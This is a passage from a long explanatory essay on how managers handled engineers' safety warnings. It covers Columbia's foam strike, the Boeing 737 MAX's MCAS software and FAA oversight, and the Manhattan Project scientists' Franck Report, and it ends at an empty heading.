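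Managers were also working towards a fixed date, 19 February 2004, when a shuttle was to carry Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, into orbit and complete the station's American core. The station was over budget and behind schedule, and if NASA missed the date, it risked losing White House and congressional support for expanding the station later. In late summer 2002, meeting the date required ten launches in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the day. By December managers expected to be one or two months late, even with staff working through the holidays.

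Senior officials told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that they had not applied undue pressure. Staff in both the shuttle and station programmes said otherwise, and the Board judged that the evidence supported the staff. The Board was more cautious about whether the date changed anyone's decisions, writing that it "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled both foam strikes.

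Linda Ham's emails are the best evidence that schedule pressure affected NASA's response to the foam strike. Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, which ran Columbia's flight, and also helped lead preparations for the next flight, by Atlantis. On 21 January she reread the case for flying after STS-112 and wrote to Dittemore that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". She had attended the review that accepted it and had not objected. If foam turned out to be dangerous, NASA would have to solve the problem before Atlantis could fly, which would threaten the Node 2 date. The Board concluded that the programme's concern about the strike was mainly about the schedule, not the shuttle in orbit.

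### Three requests for pictures

NASA's film analysts spotted the strike on 17 January, the day after launch. No camera had a clear view of the impact, partly because one had a badly maintained lens and was out of focus. The analysts had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its climb. Their chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center, to get military pictures of the wing in orbit, and Hale agreed to look into it.

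Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to work out what the foam had done. Its NASA co-chair was Rodney Rocha, a structural engineer at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. On 21 January the team agreed that it needed pictures to judge the damage and made two requests. Bob White, a manager at United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, telephoned Lambert Austin, the head of shuttle systems integration. Rocha emailed Paul Shack, a manager in Johnson's engineering department, asking, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

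The team would normally have requested photographs through the managers running the flight. But those managers had given it little direction beyond a deadline, so it used the engineers' own chain of command. Shuttle managers later described the request as something engineers would have liked but the mission didn't need.

Hale and Austin both contacted the military, which began looking for telescopes and other equipment that could photograph Columbia. On the morning of 22 January Austin told Ham about it. She asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and none did. NASA cancelled the request at 8:30 am, within 90 minutes of making it. Ham later said she had not known that the Debris Assessment Team, which was analysing the strike, wanted pictures, but she had not asked the team.

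According to notes the Board obtained, Ham said that NASA could do nothing about any damage it saw and that the programme did not want to spend the resources. She also worried that turning Columbia to face the cameras would interrupt its science experiments. Managers expected the pictures to be poor, but nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could photograph. The Board found no evidence that anyone had asked about the likely quality or cost.

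The engineers did not know that Ham's refusal was partly a reaction to Hale's call, and they took it as a direct and final answer to their own request. A United Space Alliance manager told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". When the Board asked the engineers what that meant, most of them shrugged. They had to show that the damage was dangerous before they could get the pictures they wanted for assessing the danger.

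On 22 January the team decided it could not claim a mandatory need for the pictures. Rocha then wrote an email calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He warned that severe damage in the worst place "could present potentially grave hazards", and mentioned the posters on which NASA told staff to speak up if something was not safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but did not send it. He told the Board he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The next day Barbara Conte, who worked in Mission Control's organisation, offered to pursue the pictures through her own channels. Rocha declined because he thought managers who had already said no would not change their minds without firm data.

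### The impact model

Without pictures, the team had to rely on calculation. Its main tool was Crater, a formula that estimates how deep debris will cut into a tile.

In the version that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board published, the predicted depth doubles when the debris is twice as long and twice as wide. Depth also depends on how far the debris's speed at right angles to the tile exceeds the speed needed to break the tile's coating, but doubling that excess deepens the cut by only about 60%. Denser debris cuts deeper, while a stronger or denser tile reduces the depth.

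The tests behind the formula used pieces of no more than 3 cubic inches. Columbia's foam was about 400 times that size, by the Board's best estimate. The formula was valid for diameters up to 2 inches, but the analyst entered 6.

For Columbia, Crater predicted a cut deeper than the tile, which meant that hot gas might reach the aluminium skin. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overstated the damage in tests with small objects and because it ignored the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The second reason had some merit, but the first depended on Crater erring in the same direction for an object 400 times larger, and nobody knew how accurate it was outside its tested range.

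The analyst who ran the calculation had used Crater only twice before and had doubts about using it here. Boeing had just moved this work from California to Houston, and he did not consult the more experienced engineers in California.

The team gave less attention to the panels on the wing's front edge. A similar formula, based on 1984 tests with small cylinders of ice, indicated that debris hitting a panel at more than 15 degrees would go through it. In one of the team's possible flight paths, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that foam would not penetrate at that angle because it is less dense than ice. Some were uneasy about this, but nobody analyzed it further.

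In July 2003 the Board's investigators fired a block of foam at a real wing panel, at about the speed of the strike. It knocked a hole roughly 16 inches (41 cm) across. The test refuted the belief that foam could not break a panel, though it could not show the exact shape of the hole in Columbia's wing.

### The briefing on 24 January

On 22 January, about an hour after NASA cancelled the pictures, Ham wrote to Austin and a colleague to ask whether they could say that foam was never dangerous, given its low density. Austin's answer that afternoon began "NO". He wrote that foam could do enough damage for the shuttle to lose part of its structure on re-entry, and he listed the panels among the most critical areas.

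Calvin Schomburg, a Johnson engineer whom managers treated as their expert on the heat shield, also acknowledged that a large enough piece could destroy the shuttle. But he expected only a shallow gouge across two or three tiles, as on earlier flights. The managers trusted him and sought no other opinion. The Board noted that his expertise did not extend to the panels.

By then Mission Control had reassured the crew. On 23 January a flight director emailed Columbia's commander and pilot about the strike so that a reporter's question would not surprise them. He said there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

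The Debris Assessment Team presented its findings at 7 am the next day to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room for the flight. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The presenters said they did not know where the foam had hit and were using Crater far beyond its tested range. They concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight. Within an hour, managers were treating this as the stronger claim that there was no danger.

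At 8 am McCormack summarised the findings aloud for Ham's team, without the engineers' charts. He said that the size of the foam and where it had hit were very uncertain, but that the analysis did not indicate a burn-through. Ham asked whether this was only a turnaround issue, and McCormack agreed. Nobody asked a technical question about the analysis. Schomburg added his own reassurance, but some participants listening by telephone could not hear him. The official minutes do not mention the strike. Ham's team met five times during the 16-day flight, although the rules called for a meeting every day.

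Some engineers kept worrying. Bob Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist at NASA's Langley Research Center, feared that hot gas might burn through into the wheel well during re-entry, and he arranged to simulate a landing with two flat tyres. He sent his favourable results to a wide group of engineers, including Rocha. He shared the worst results only with his own managers and a few engineers at Johnson, and his concerns never reached Ham's team.

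### Eight missed opportunities

Besides the three requests, the Board counted eight moments when someone could have taken a step that might have revealed the damage.

| Date | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January | Rocha asked an engineering manager whether the crew would inspect the wing | He got no answer |
| 21 January | Austin told Ham's team that the crew had filmed the tank as it separated | Nobody asked astronaut David Brown for the rest of his film |
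| 21 January | NASA headquarters staff discussed pictures with the government's imaging agency | Nobody acted |
| 22 January | Hale asked the military to start planning | Ham ended the effort |
| 22 January | Mike Card, a safety manager at headquarters, raised the pictures with a safety manager at Johnson | Nobody acted |
| 22 January | Card raised them with O'Connor | O'Connor deferred to the shuttle managers |
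| 23 January | Conte passed Rocha's concern to the flight director for re-entry, LeRoy Cain | Cain checked with a colleague and called it "a dead issue" |
| 29 January | Card discussed a military offer of pictures with William Readdy, NASA's head of space flight | Readdy accepted on condition that it did not interfere with the mission, and the military took none |

These opportunities were not equally valuable. Brown's film could have shown that foam was missing from the tank, but not what the foam had done to the wing. Hale's call was a late response to Page's request, so the Columbia Accident Investigation Board in effect counted the same effort twice. The three conversations with Card stand out because they involved safety officials, who had the standing to insist on pictures. The Board concluded that the silence of the programme's safety staff removed one of the checks on its managers.

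### Could NASA have saved the crew?

Ham and Schomburg both thought that nothing could be done about serious damage. NASA studied whether that was true only after the accident, at the Board's request. Its study assumed that managers asked for pictures by the third day of the flight, that the pictures were inconclusive, and that a spacewalk on the fifth day revealed the hole. If the crew then reduced their activity, the canisters removing carbon dioxide from the cabin would last until the morning of 15 February. Atlantis was already being prepared for launch on 1 March. Crews working around the clock could have had it ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary test, which would have left five days to reach Columbia and bring its crew across by spacewalk.

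The Board called this plan "challenging but feasible". The preparation and countdown would have had to go perfectly, and Atlantis would have flown with the same foam problem. NASA also considered a repair, in which astronauts would have packed the hole with metal scraps and a bag of water that would freeze. NASA rated the repair as high risk because it could not verify that the patch would survive re-entry.

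The Board thought a rescue was conceivable if managers had known of the damage before 22 January, the seventh day of the flight. Page's request left time for that, but the requests on 21 January left almost none, and five of the eight missed opportunities came on 22 January or later. Rocha wrote his unsent email on 22 January, which was probably too late for this rescue, although he could not have known that.

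### How the Board compared the two accidents

In *The Columbia Accident*, an April 2003 presentation to the Board, Vaughan (2003) asked whether the loss echoed Challenger. The Board devoted a chapter of its report to the comparison and answered that it did. It argued that NASA had accepted foam strikes as it had accepted eroded O-rings, by treating each safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe. It also found that managers had again required engineers to prove that a situation was unsafe. It judged that the four launches planned for the five months up to Node 2 would have needed about as much preparation work as NASA was doing just before Challenger.

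The Board concluded that NASA's organisational culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam", according to the news report *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. Board member Steven Wallace said of the same problem in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find ‘echoes’ of previous shuttle disaster*: "It didn't get fixed last time." The Board also warned that NASA would resist the organisational changes it recommended.

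The comparison does not independently support Vaughan's theory of Challenger. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, she largely wrote the chapter, which applies her ideas of normalisation of deviance and structural secrecy to both accidents. But the emails, logs and transcripts from Columbia's flight do not depend on her theory, and they show the same reversal of the burden of proof that Lund described in 1986.

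Unlike Thiokol's engineers, who had put their case directly to NASA's managers on a night when no better data existed, Columbia's engineers never put theirs to Ham. They were asking only to find out how bad the damage was, which would have interrupted some experiments. Managers refused, and then treated the engineers' failure to prove a danger as reassurance.

The refusal also affected what the engineers came to believe. On 26 January 2003, after Boeing's analysts told him they were confident in their work, Rocha wrote to his managers that the last remaining case posed no danger to the flight. The next day a manager at Johnson asked him and several other engineers whether they agreed that the foam strike was not a safety issue. They all said yes, whereas no engineer at Thiokol had spoken in favour of launching Challenger. Most of the structural engineers at Johnson still wanted the pictures.

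## What happened to the questions Boeing's engineers raised about the 737 MAX?

Boeing's engineers had years to make their case, while those at Thiokol and NASA were arguing about a single flight and had hours or days. Between 2012 and 2018, Boeing employees raised questions about the 737 MAX airliner, mostly in emails about one feature at a time. Each time, a colleague or manager gave an answer that let the work continue.

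Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 aboard. Most of the evidence about the questions Boeing's engineers raised before the crashes comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, drawing on an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

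### The engines and the software

The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low to the ground. The MAX's larger engines would not fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing, and lengthened the nose gear by about 8 inches (20 cm).

This changed how the aircraft handled. A wing's lift increases with its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, until the angle becomes too steep and the wing stalls. As the MAX approached that point, its large engine casings also produced lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which tended to tip the nose up further.

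Boeing dealt with this in software, through the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a dangerously steep angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

On 30 March 2016, late in development, Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved a redesign of MCAS. It let the software move the stabiliser further at low speed, which the aircraft needed to meet the rules on behaviour near a stall. But airliners fly slowly mainly after take-off and before landing, when they have little height to recover from a mistake. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the redesigned system failed.

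The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS would push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. The pilots could bring the nose back up, but MCAS would push it down again if the false reading continued. This happened more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. To stop it, the crew had to flip two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. Boeing expected crews to do this in time, although most had never heard of MCAS.

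Boeing required that MCAS "not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane". But neither Boeing nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, classed it as a safety-critical system. That label would have brought closer scrutiny.

### The promise of no simulator training

Boeing had not planned to build the 737 MAX. In December 2010 its main competitor, Airbus, launched the A320neo, with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. The next month James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737 and that Boeing should probably build a new aircraft by the end of the decade.

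That spring, according to press reports cited by the House committee, the head of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive to say that American was about to buy hundreds of Airbus aircraft. In July American ordered 260 of them and agreed to buy 100 re-engined 737s if Boeing built them. Boeing launched the MAX in August. An industry analyst estimated that re-engining the 737 would cost about $3 billion and a new aircraft about $10 billion.

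Airlines also wanted to avoid the expense of retraining. Boeing promised that pilots who already flew the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training, which Teal described as a "design objective" of the programme. In a December 2011 contract, Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines at least $1 million for every MAX it delivered if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million on this one customer.

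Any new feature that might need explaining to pilots now threatened the programme's finances. In June 2013 Boeing staff met to discuss how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, emphasising it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", and the staff agreed to call it an addition to an existing system. On 30 March 2016, hours after the more powerful version was approved, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who granted the request did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

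In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training that it estimated would take about two hours. The following March, Forkner wrote about possible simulator training, "Boeing will not allow that to happen." Federal prosecutors later charged him with fraud, and a Texas jury acquitted him in 2022.

Schedule pressure was as visible at Boeing as at NASA. Like the countdown screensaver NASA's managers had, a clock in the MAX managers' conference room counted down to the first time Boeing powered up the aircraft and then to its first flight. Leverkuhn called the clock an "excitement generator" and said that one of the programme's mantras was "the value of a day". In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the retesting of the MAX's electronics to save money, and considered cutting 8,000 hours of work on an engineering simulator.

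### What the employees asked

The first sign of trouble with MCAS came in a simulator in November 2012, when a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an erroneous activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's formal hazard assessments used the same word for what could follow a response that slow. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing's engineers recorded the test result in at least six versions of an internal document on MCAS's requirements between 2015 and 2018, but the company did not plan any extra training in response. Boeing told the House committee that it had no record of giving the document to the FAA, and that no rule required it to.

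In February 2013 a Boeing engineer proposed adding synthetic airspeed, a speed that a computer calculates independently so that pilots can check the measured one. Boeing had already fitted it to the larger 787. Managers rejected the proposal because of its cost and because it could have jeopardised the promise on simulator training. Although the proposal was not about MCAS, it might have helped the Lion Air crews, whose instruments were unreliable. On the flight before the crash, warnings appeared that the aircraft's airspeed readings disagreed, as did its altitude readings.

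In what looks in hindsight like the most important question, a Boeing engineer asked in an email on 17 December 2015 whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" (AOA is the angle of attack). It was, and Boeing delivered the aircraft with that weakness. MCAS was less powerful when the engineer asked, but Boeing should have reopened the question after the redesign three months later, which made a false reading far more dangerous.

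A test flight on 13 June 2016 prompted two more questions about MCAS. The software had worked against the pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft, which means setting the stabiliser so that the nose stays where the pilot wants it. One engineer raised concerns about this and about the effect of faulty sensor data, but colleagues discounted them, the test pilots most firmly. On 16 June another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. Four days later a colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", except that "the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and over time end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. This is largely what happened to the crews in both crashes.

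Boeing found a related fault in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. A cockpit warning meant to light up when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed could not do so on more than 80% of the aircraft, because the software had tied it to an optional display. Boeing had tested that software in 2015 and missed the problem. It decided to delay the fix until 2020, when it would launch a later model. It also drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and the manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 described the warning as if it worked. The FAA's safety rules did not require the warning, but Boeing had included it in the certified design, so every aircraft had to have a working one.

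The last and most forceful warning came from Ed Pierson, a retired naval officer and senior supervisor at the factory in Renton, Washington. On 9 June 2018 he wrote to Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, about the pressure to meet production targets and its effect on quality. "Frankly right now all my internal warning bells are going off," he wrote, adding that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft. Campbell met him five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told Campbell the military would stop production over problems like these, and that Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production and brought back retired workers to help.

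Pierson warned about workmanship and did not mention MCAS. The connection between his warning and the Lion Air crash is weak, although the House committee notes that the crash came three months after the meeting. The day before the crash, a mechanic in Indonesia had fitted the faulty sensor, a second-hand part rebuilt by a repair shop in Florida. Nobody has shown that a factory fault caused the sensor on the Ethiopian aircraft to fail.

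### No single refusal

The airspeed proposal is the only one of these cases in which managers plainly rejected a specific safety feature. Pierson got a hearing, but production did not stop. The questions about MCAS ended at a lower level, with a colleague's reply or an entry in a document. None of these cases had an equivalent of Thiokol's private caucus.

At Boeing, the builders are harder to separate from the people who overruled them. Unlike Thiokol's engineers, Boeing's engineers and test pilots rejected some of the concerns themselves, and the House committee listed "faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers" first among the causes. A manager who had asked the experts in June 2016 whether MCAS was safe would probably have heard that it was.

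Boeing's answers also depended on one another. It accepted a single sensor because it assumed pilots would correct any false activation. The 2012 simulator result was evidence that they might not do so quickly enough, but Boeing treated it as a separate matter. The same assumption supported leaving MCAS out of the manual, which made it harder for pilots to recognise what was going wrong. The concerns would have been much more alarming in a single memo, but nobody is known to have written one.

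Teal was the person best placed to combine them. He told committee staff that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to it. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he supervised: "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". His account closely fits Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy. The June 2013 agreement about how to describe MCAS does not fit it, because the staff involved were deliberately choosing what regulators would notice.

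Curtis Ewbank, a former Boeing engineer, made a similar complaint about how Boeing presented the aircraft to regulators, calling it a "slice and dice" approach, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), also by Democratic staff.

### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer. Some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, approve designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. The Senate committee reported that in early 2021 the FAA's Seattle office had 25 engineers and technical project managers to oversee about 1,500 of these representatives.

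Authorised representatives could, in principle, report a danger directly to the FAA. The engineer who asked about the single sensor in 2015 was an authorised representative. So was the engineer who raised concerns after the test flight in June 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA. At least four other representatives knew about the slow response in the simulator, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them reported it. Another had agreed to the plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. The committee acknowledged that not all of this broke FAA rules.

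A 2016 internal survey suggests one reason for the silence. Of the Boeing representatives who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A representative may also have accepted colleagues' reassurances, as Columbia's engineers eventually did. These explanations call for different remedies, and the survey can't show which applied to MCAS.

FAA specialists did object to the MAX, but over a different danger. If an engine broke apart in flight, fragments could cut the cable that moves the rudder. In 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to comply with the relevant rule without changing the design. At least six specialists refused to agree, which triggered a formal safety review. In January 2017 an expert panel found that the proposal fell below the minimum level of safety, and the review board agreed. The responsible manager replied that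 the FAA had followed all its rules and procedures, and the agency certified the MAX in March.

The House committee counted 18 FAA officials, four of them managers, who had recommended otherwise. It accepted that FAA managers have the right to overrule their experts, but criticised them for doing so without substantively answering the experts' concerns. The overruled warning was properly documented, but neither crash involved the rudder cable, and the danger it described has not occurred on the MAX.

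The same thing happened on the 787, where Boeing removed copper foil that protected part of the wing from lightning. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers approved the change a week later. Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without the foil, and one FAA official told committee staff that he thought this was deliberate, because the cost of scrapping the wings put pressure on the agency to agree. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, thought Boeing was free to build what it liked at its own financial risk, as long as it delivered nothing that the FAA had not approved.

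An earlier dispute, over the 787's lithium-ion battery, ended differently. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who also sat on the rudder-cable review board, told the Senate committee that a colleague had warned managers the battery could cause an uncontrolled fire unless it had a fireproof enclosure. After battery fires grounded the 787 in 2013, the FAA required a steel box around the battery.

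### The estimate of 15 more crashes

After the Lion Air crash, neither Boeing's bulletin to pilots nor the FAA's emergency directive mentioned MCAS by name. The FAA had named the system in a draft and then deleted the reference. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it. In December Boeing told the FAA that it had not updated its failure analyses after the 2016 redesign, and that before certification it had never tested in a simulator the combination of failures that could trigger MCAS.

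That same month the FAA estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged, using its standard method for deciding whether a fault on an airliner needs correcting. It projected as many as 15 more fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the remaining life of the fleet. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

That decision was less reckless than the estimate makes it sound, because the estimate covered the fleet's whole working life. If that were 30 years, 15 crashes would average one every two years, and officials may have seen little risk in flying for the few months until a software fix was ready. But the estimate rested on guesses about how often sensors fail and how well pilots cope, and one of the few MAX aircraft then flying had already crashed. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft with little risk to safety, though it would have cost Boeing and the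 airlines a great deal.

The FAA repeatedly justified its decision by saying it lacked the data to ground the aircraft. NASA's managers had reasoned the same way about cold O-rings and foam. Before certification, Boeing had to show that the MAX was safe, at least on paper. Once the aircraft was in service, the burden of proof moved to anyone who wanted to stop it, and even an official forecast of 15 crashes did not meet it. Bahrami, who was responsible for aviation safety at the FAA, told committee staff a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the forecast.

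In January 2019 Boeing was still defending its decision to leave MCAS out of the training material. It wrote to the FAA that its reasons remained "valid" and argued that pilots only needed to read about the system. The FAA warned Boeing on 1 March that the changes might need more training than that. Nine days later the second MAX crashed. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did so on 13 March.

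### Boeing's reply and the limits of the House report

Boeing's main defence was that it had followed the rules, and the FAA largely agreed. A February 2019 draft of the agency's review found no violation in how Boeing had certified MCAS, though it noted that both Boeing and the FAA had relied on assumptions, including one about how fast pilots would respond. The House committee argued that if an aircraft that met the rules crashed twice in five months, the rules were defective. That is a good argument for changing the rules, as Congress did in 2020, but it does not show that any particular Boeing employee acted wrongly.

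Boeing could also point to the flight just before the Lion Air crash. The same aircraft, with the same faulty sensor, pushed its nose down in the same way, and the crew turned off the power to the stabiliser and landed safely. The procedure Boeing was counting on worked, but only after a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem. Mistakes by others also contributed to the crash. The captain of the earlier flight did not record in the maintenance log that the crew had cut the power, so the next crew did not learn of it. Investigators also rejected photographs that the mechanic had supplied as proof of the sensor repair, because they showed a different aircraft.

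Only the majority party's staff wrote the House report, and its chairmen were not trying to be neutral. In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), Peter DeFazio accused Boeing of acting under pressure to "deliver profits for Wall Street". Hindsight is a more serious problem than partisanship. The investigators searched 600,000 pages already knowing which part had failed, and any large engineering programme produces many worried emails. The report doesn't show how many other concerns Boeing's engineers raised about the MAX, or how many of those their colleagues were right to dismiss, so nobody can tell whether the question about the single sensor stood out at the time.

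These objections apply mainly to the committee's judgements about motive and culture. The emails, the Southwest contract and the interviews with Teal and Leverkuhn are evidence regardless of their publishers' politics. Boeing also conceded a good deal through its later changes. Its new version of MCAS compares both sensors and does not activate repeatedly, and in January 2020 the company recommended simulator training for MAX pilots. With these changes, Boeing addressed the questions of December 2015 and June 2016 and gave up the promise that had made them so awkward.

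### The criminal case

In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA about MCAS, but agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid a settlement and improved its compliance with anti-fraud laws. In 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-air, prosecutors decided Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the terms.

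The Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea in May 2025, after the change of president, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Under the new deal, Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million to the victims' families, and to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. Prosecutors said a jury might acquit the company and leave it with no further punishment, as Yamat reported in *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court* (2026). Judge O'Connor thought the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability", but he ruled that he had no power to block it and dismissed the charge in November 2025.

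Thirty-one families appealed. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, argued that prosecutors had not properly consulted them, while Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 other families supported the deal. The appeals court unanimously rejected the appeal on 31 March 2026, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). In May the court refused to rehear the case, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* treats the criminal case as over and reports that payments from the new fund are about to start.

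Boeing therefore has no criminal conviction over the crashes, and no criminal jury has heard the case against the company. But O'Connor found that the victims' deaths were a direct result of Boeing's deception, Cassell writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). O'Connor reasoned that an honest account of MCAS would have led the FAA to require training that could have prevented both crashes. Because the charge concerned what Boeing told the FAA, a criminal trial would not have had to decide whether the company was wrong to set aside its employees' questions. Families are still suing for damages, and Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes preparations for a third federal jury trial over the Ethiopian crash.

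## Why did scientists' appeals against using the atomic bomb fail?

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb started work because they feared that Germany would build one first. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who left Germany when Hitler came to power, drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to develop atomic power. The scientists therefore felt the pressure to beat a rival before the government felt it. Some AI developers now make a similar argument, that a rival will build a dangerous system if they don't.

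According to CERN Courier, that fear was fading by 1944, and many of the scientists had begun to worry about a postwar nuclear arms race. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and people in the project knew that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb, but few of them asked whether they should go on. Joseph Rotblat, who left the project, was a rare exception. Richard Feynman, who later sat on the Challenger commission, worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. He told the BBC shortly before his death that in the race against the clock he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

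Most of the appeals came from the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had built the first nuclear reactor and worked out how to extract plutonium. Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*, note that some of its scientists began considering the bomb's wider consequences after finishing those tasks. Scientists at Los Alamos were still rushing to finish their work.

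### Byrnes and the Interim Committee

Szilard first tried to reach the new president, Harry Truman. In the spring of 1945 he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to appoint secretary of state. Byrnes refused to pass it on, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

Byrnes also represented Truman on the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and science administrators that advised on atomic policy. Secretary of War Henry Stimson chaired it. On 1 June, according to the meeting log quoted in Wikiwand's *Interim Committee*, Byrnes proposed the recommendation that the committee adopted, which was to use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Ptak (2008) quotes a description of the intended target as a military installation or war plant close to homes and other buildings that the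 blast would easily damage.

Four physicists formed the committee's Scientific Panel: Arthur Compton, director of the Chicago laboratory; J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of Los Alamos; Enrico Fermi; and Ernest Lawrence. Their job was to connect the project's scientists with the policymakers. On 2 June, Compton told his Chicago staff about the committee's conclusions, and some of the staff decided to write a second opinion.

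### The Franck Report

James Franck, a refugee German physicist with a Nobel Prize, chaired the group of seven who wrote the Franck Report. Szilard was a member, and Eugene Rabinowitch did most of the drafting. In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote as a few citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind, and they did not claim authority on national policy.

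The scientists argued first that the United States could not keep its monopoly. Scientists in other countries knew the basic physics, Russian scientists had understood its implications by 1940, and a country as large as the Soviet Union would almost certainly have uranium. They also argued that a bigger arsenal would not make America safe, because a weaker enemy would be tempted to strike first and American industry and population were crowded into a few large cities. They saw only two protections, an international agreement or dispersing those cities.

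Every great power had reason to want an agreement, so the obstacle was mistrust, which the United States could worsen by the way it revealed the bomb. The committee doubted that other countries would trust a nation's proposal to abolish such a weapon if that nation had built it in secret and used it without warning. The committee suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, the wartime alliance. The United States might still use it on Japan afterwards if the allies and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

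If no agreement was possible, the committee thought even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the arms race. It thought the United States should instead keep quiet and build up its lead for as long as it could. So the committee opposed a surprise attack whether or not it expected arms control to succeed, and half of its case was national self-interest.

The committee predicted the arms race well. It expected the race to begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", with other countries needing three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The committee was much worse at predicting the weapon. It expected bombs equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in about ten years, but the Nagasaki bomb reached roughly that power two months after the report. It also doubted that the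 first bombs would be powerful enough to break Japan's will to fight.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. One of Stimson's aides told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so Franck left it with an assistant, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton attached a note criticizing the committee for not considering that the bomb would probably save lives, or that if nobody used it in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what a future war would be like. Von Hippel and Yoshida write that Stimson responded by asking the Scientific Panel for its view, but the museum is unsure whether he ever saw the report. Rabinowitch remembered feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the scientists.

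### The Scientific Panel's answer

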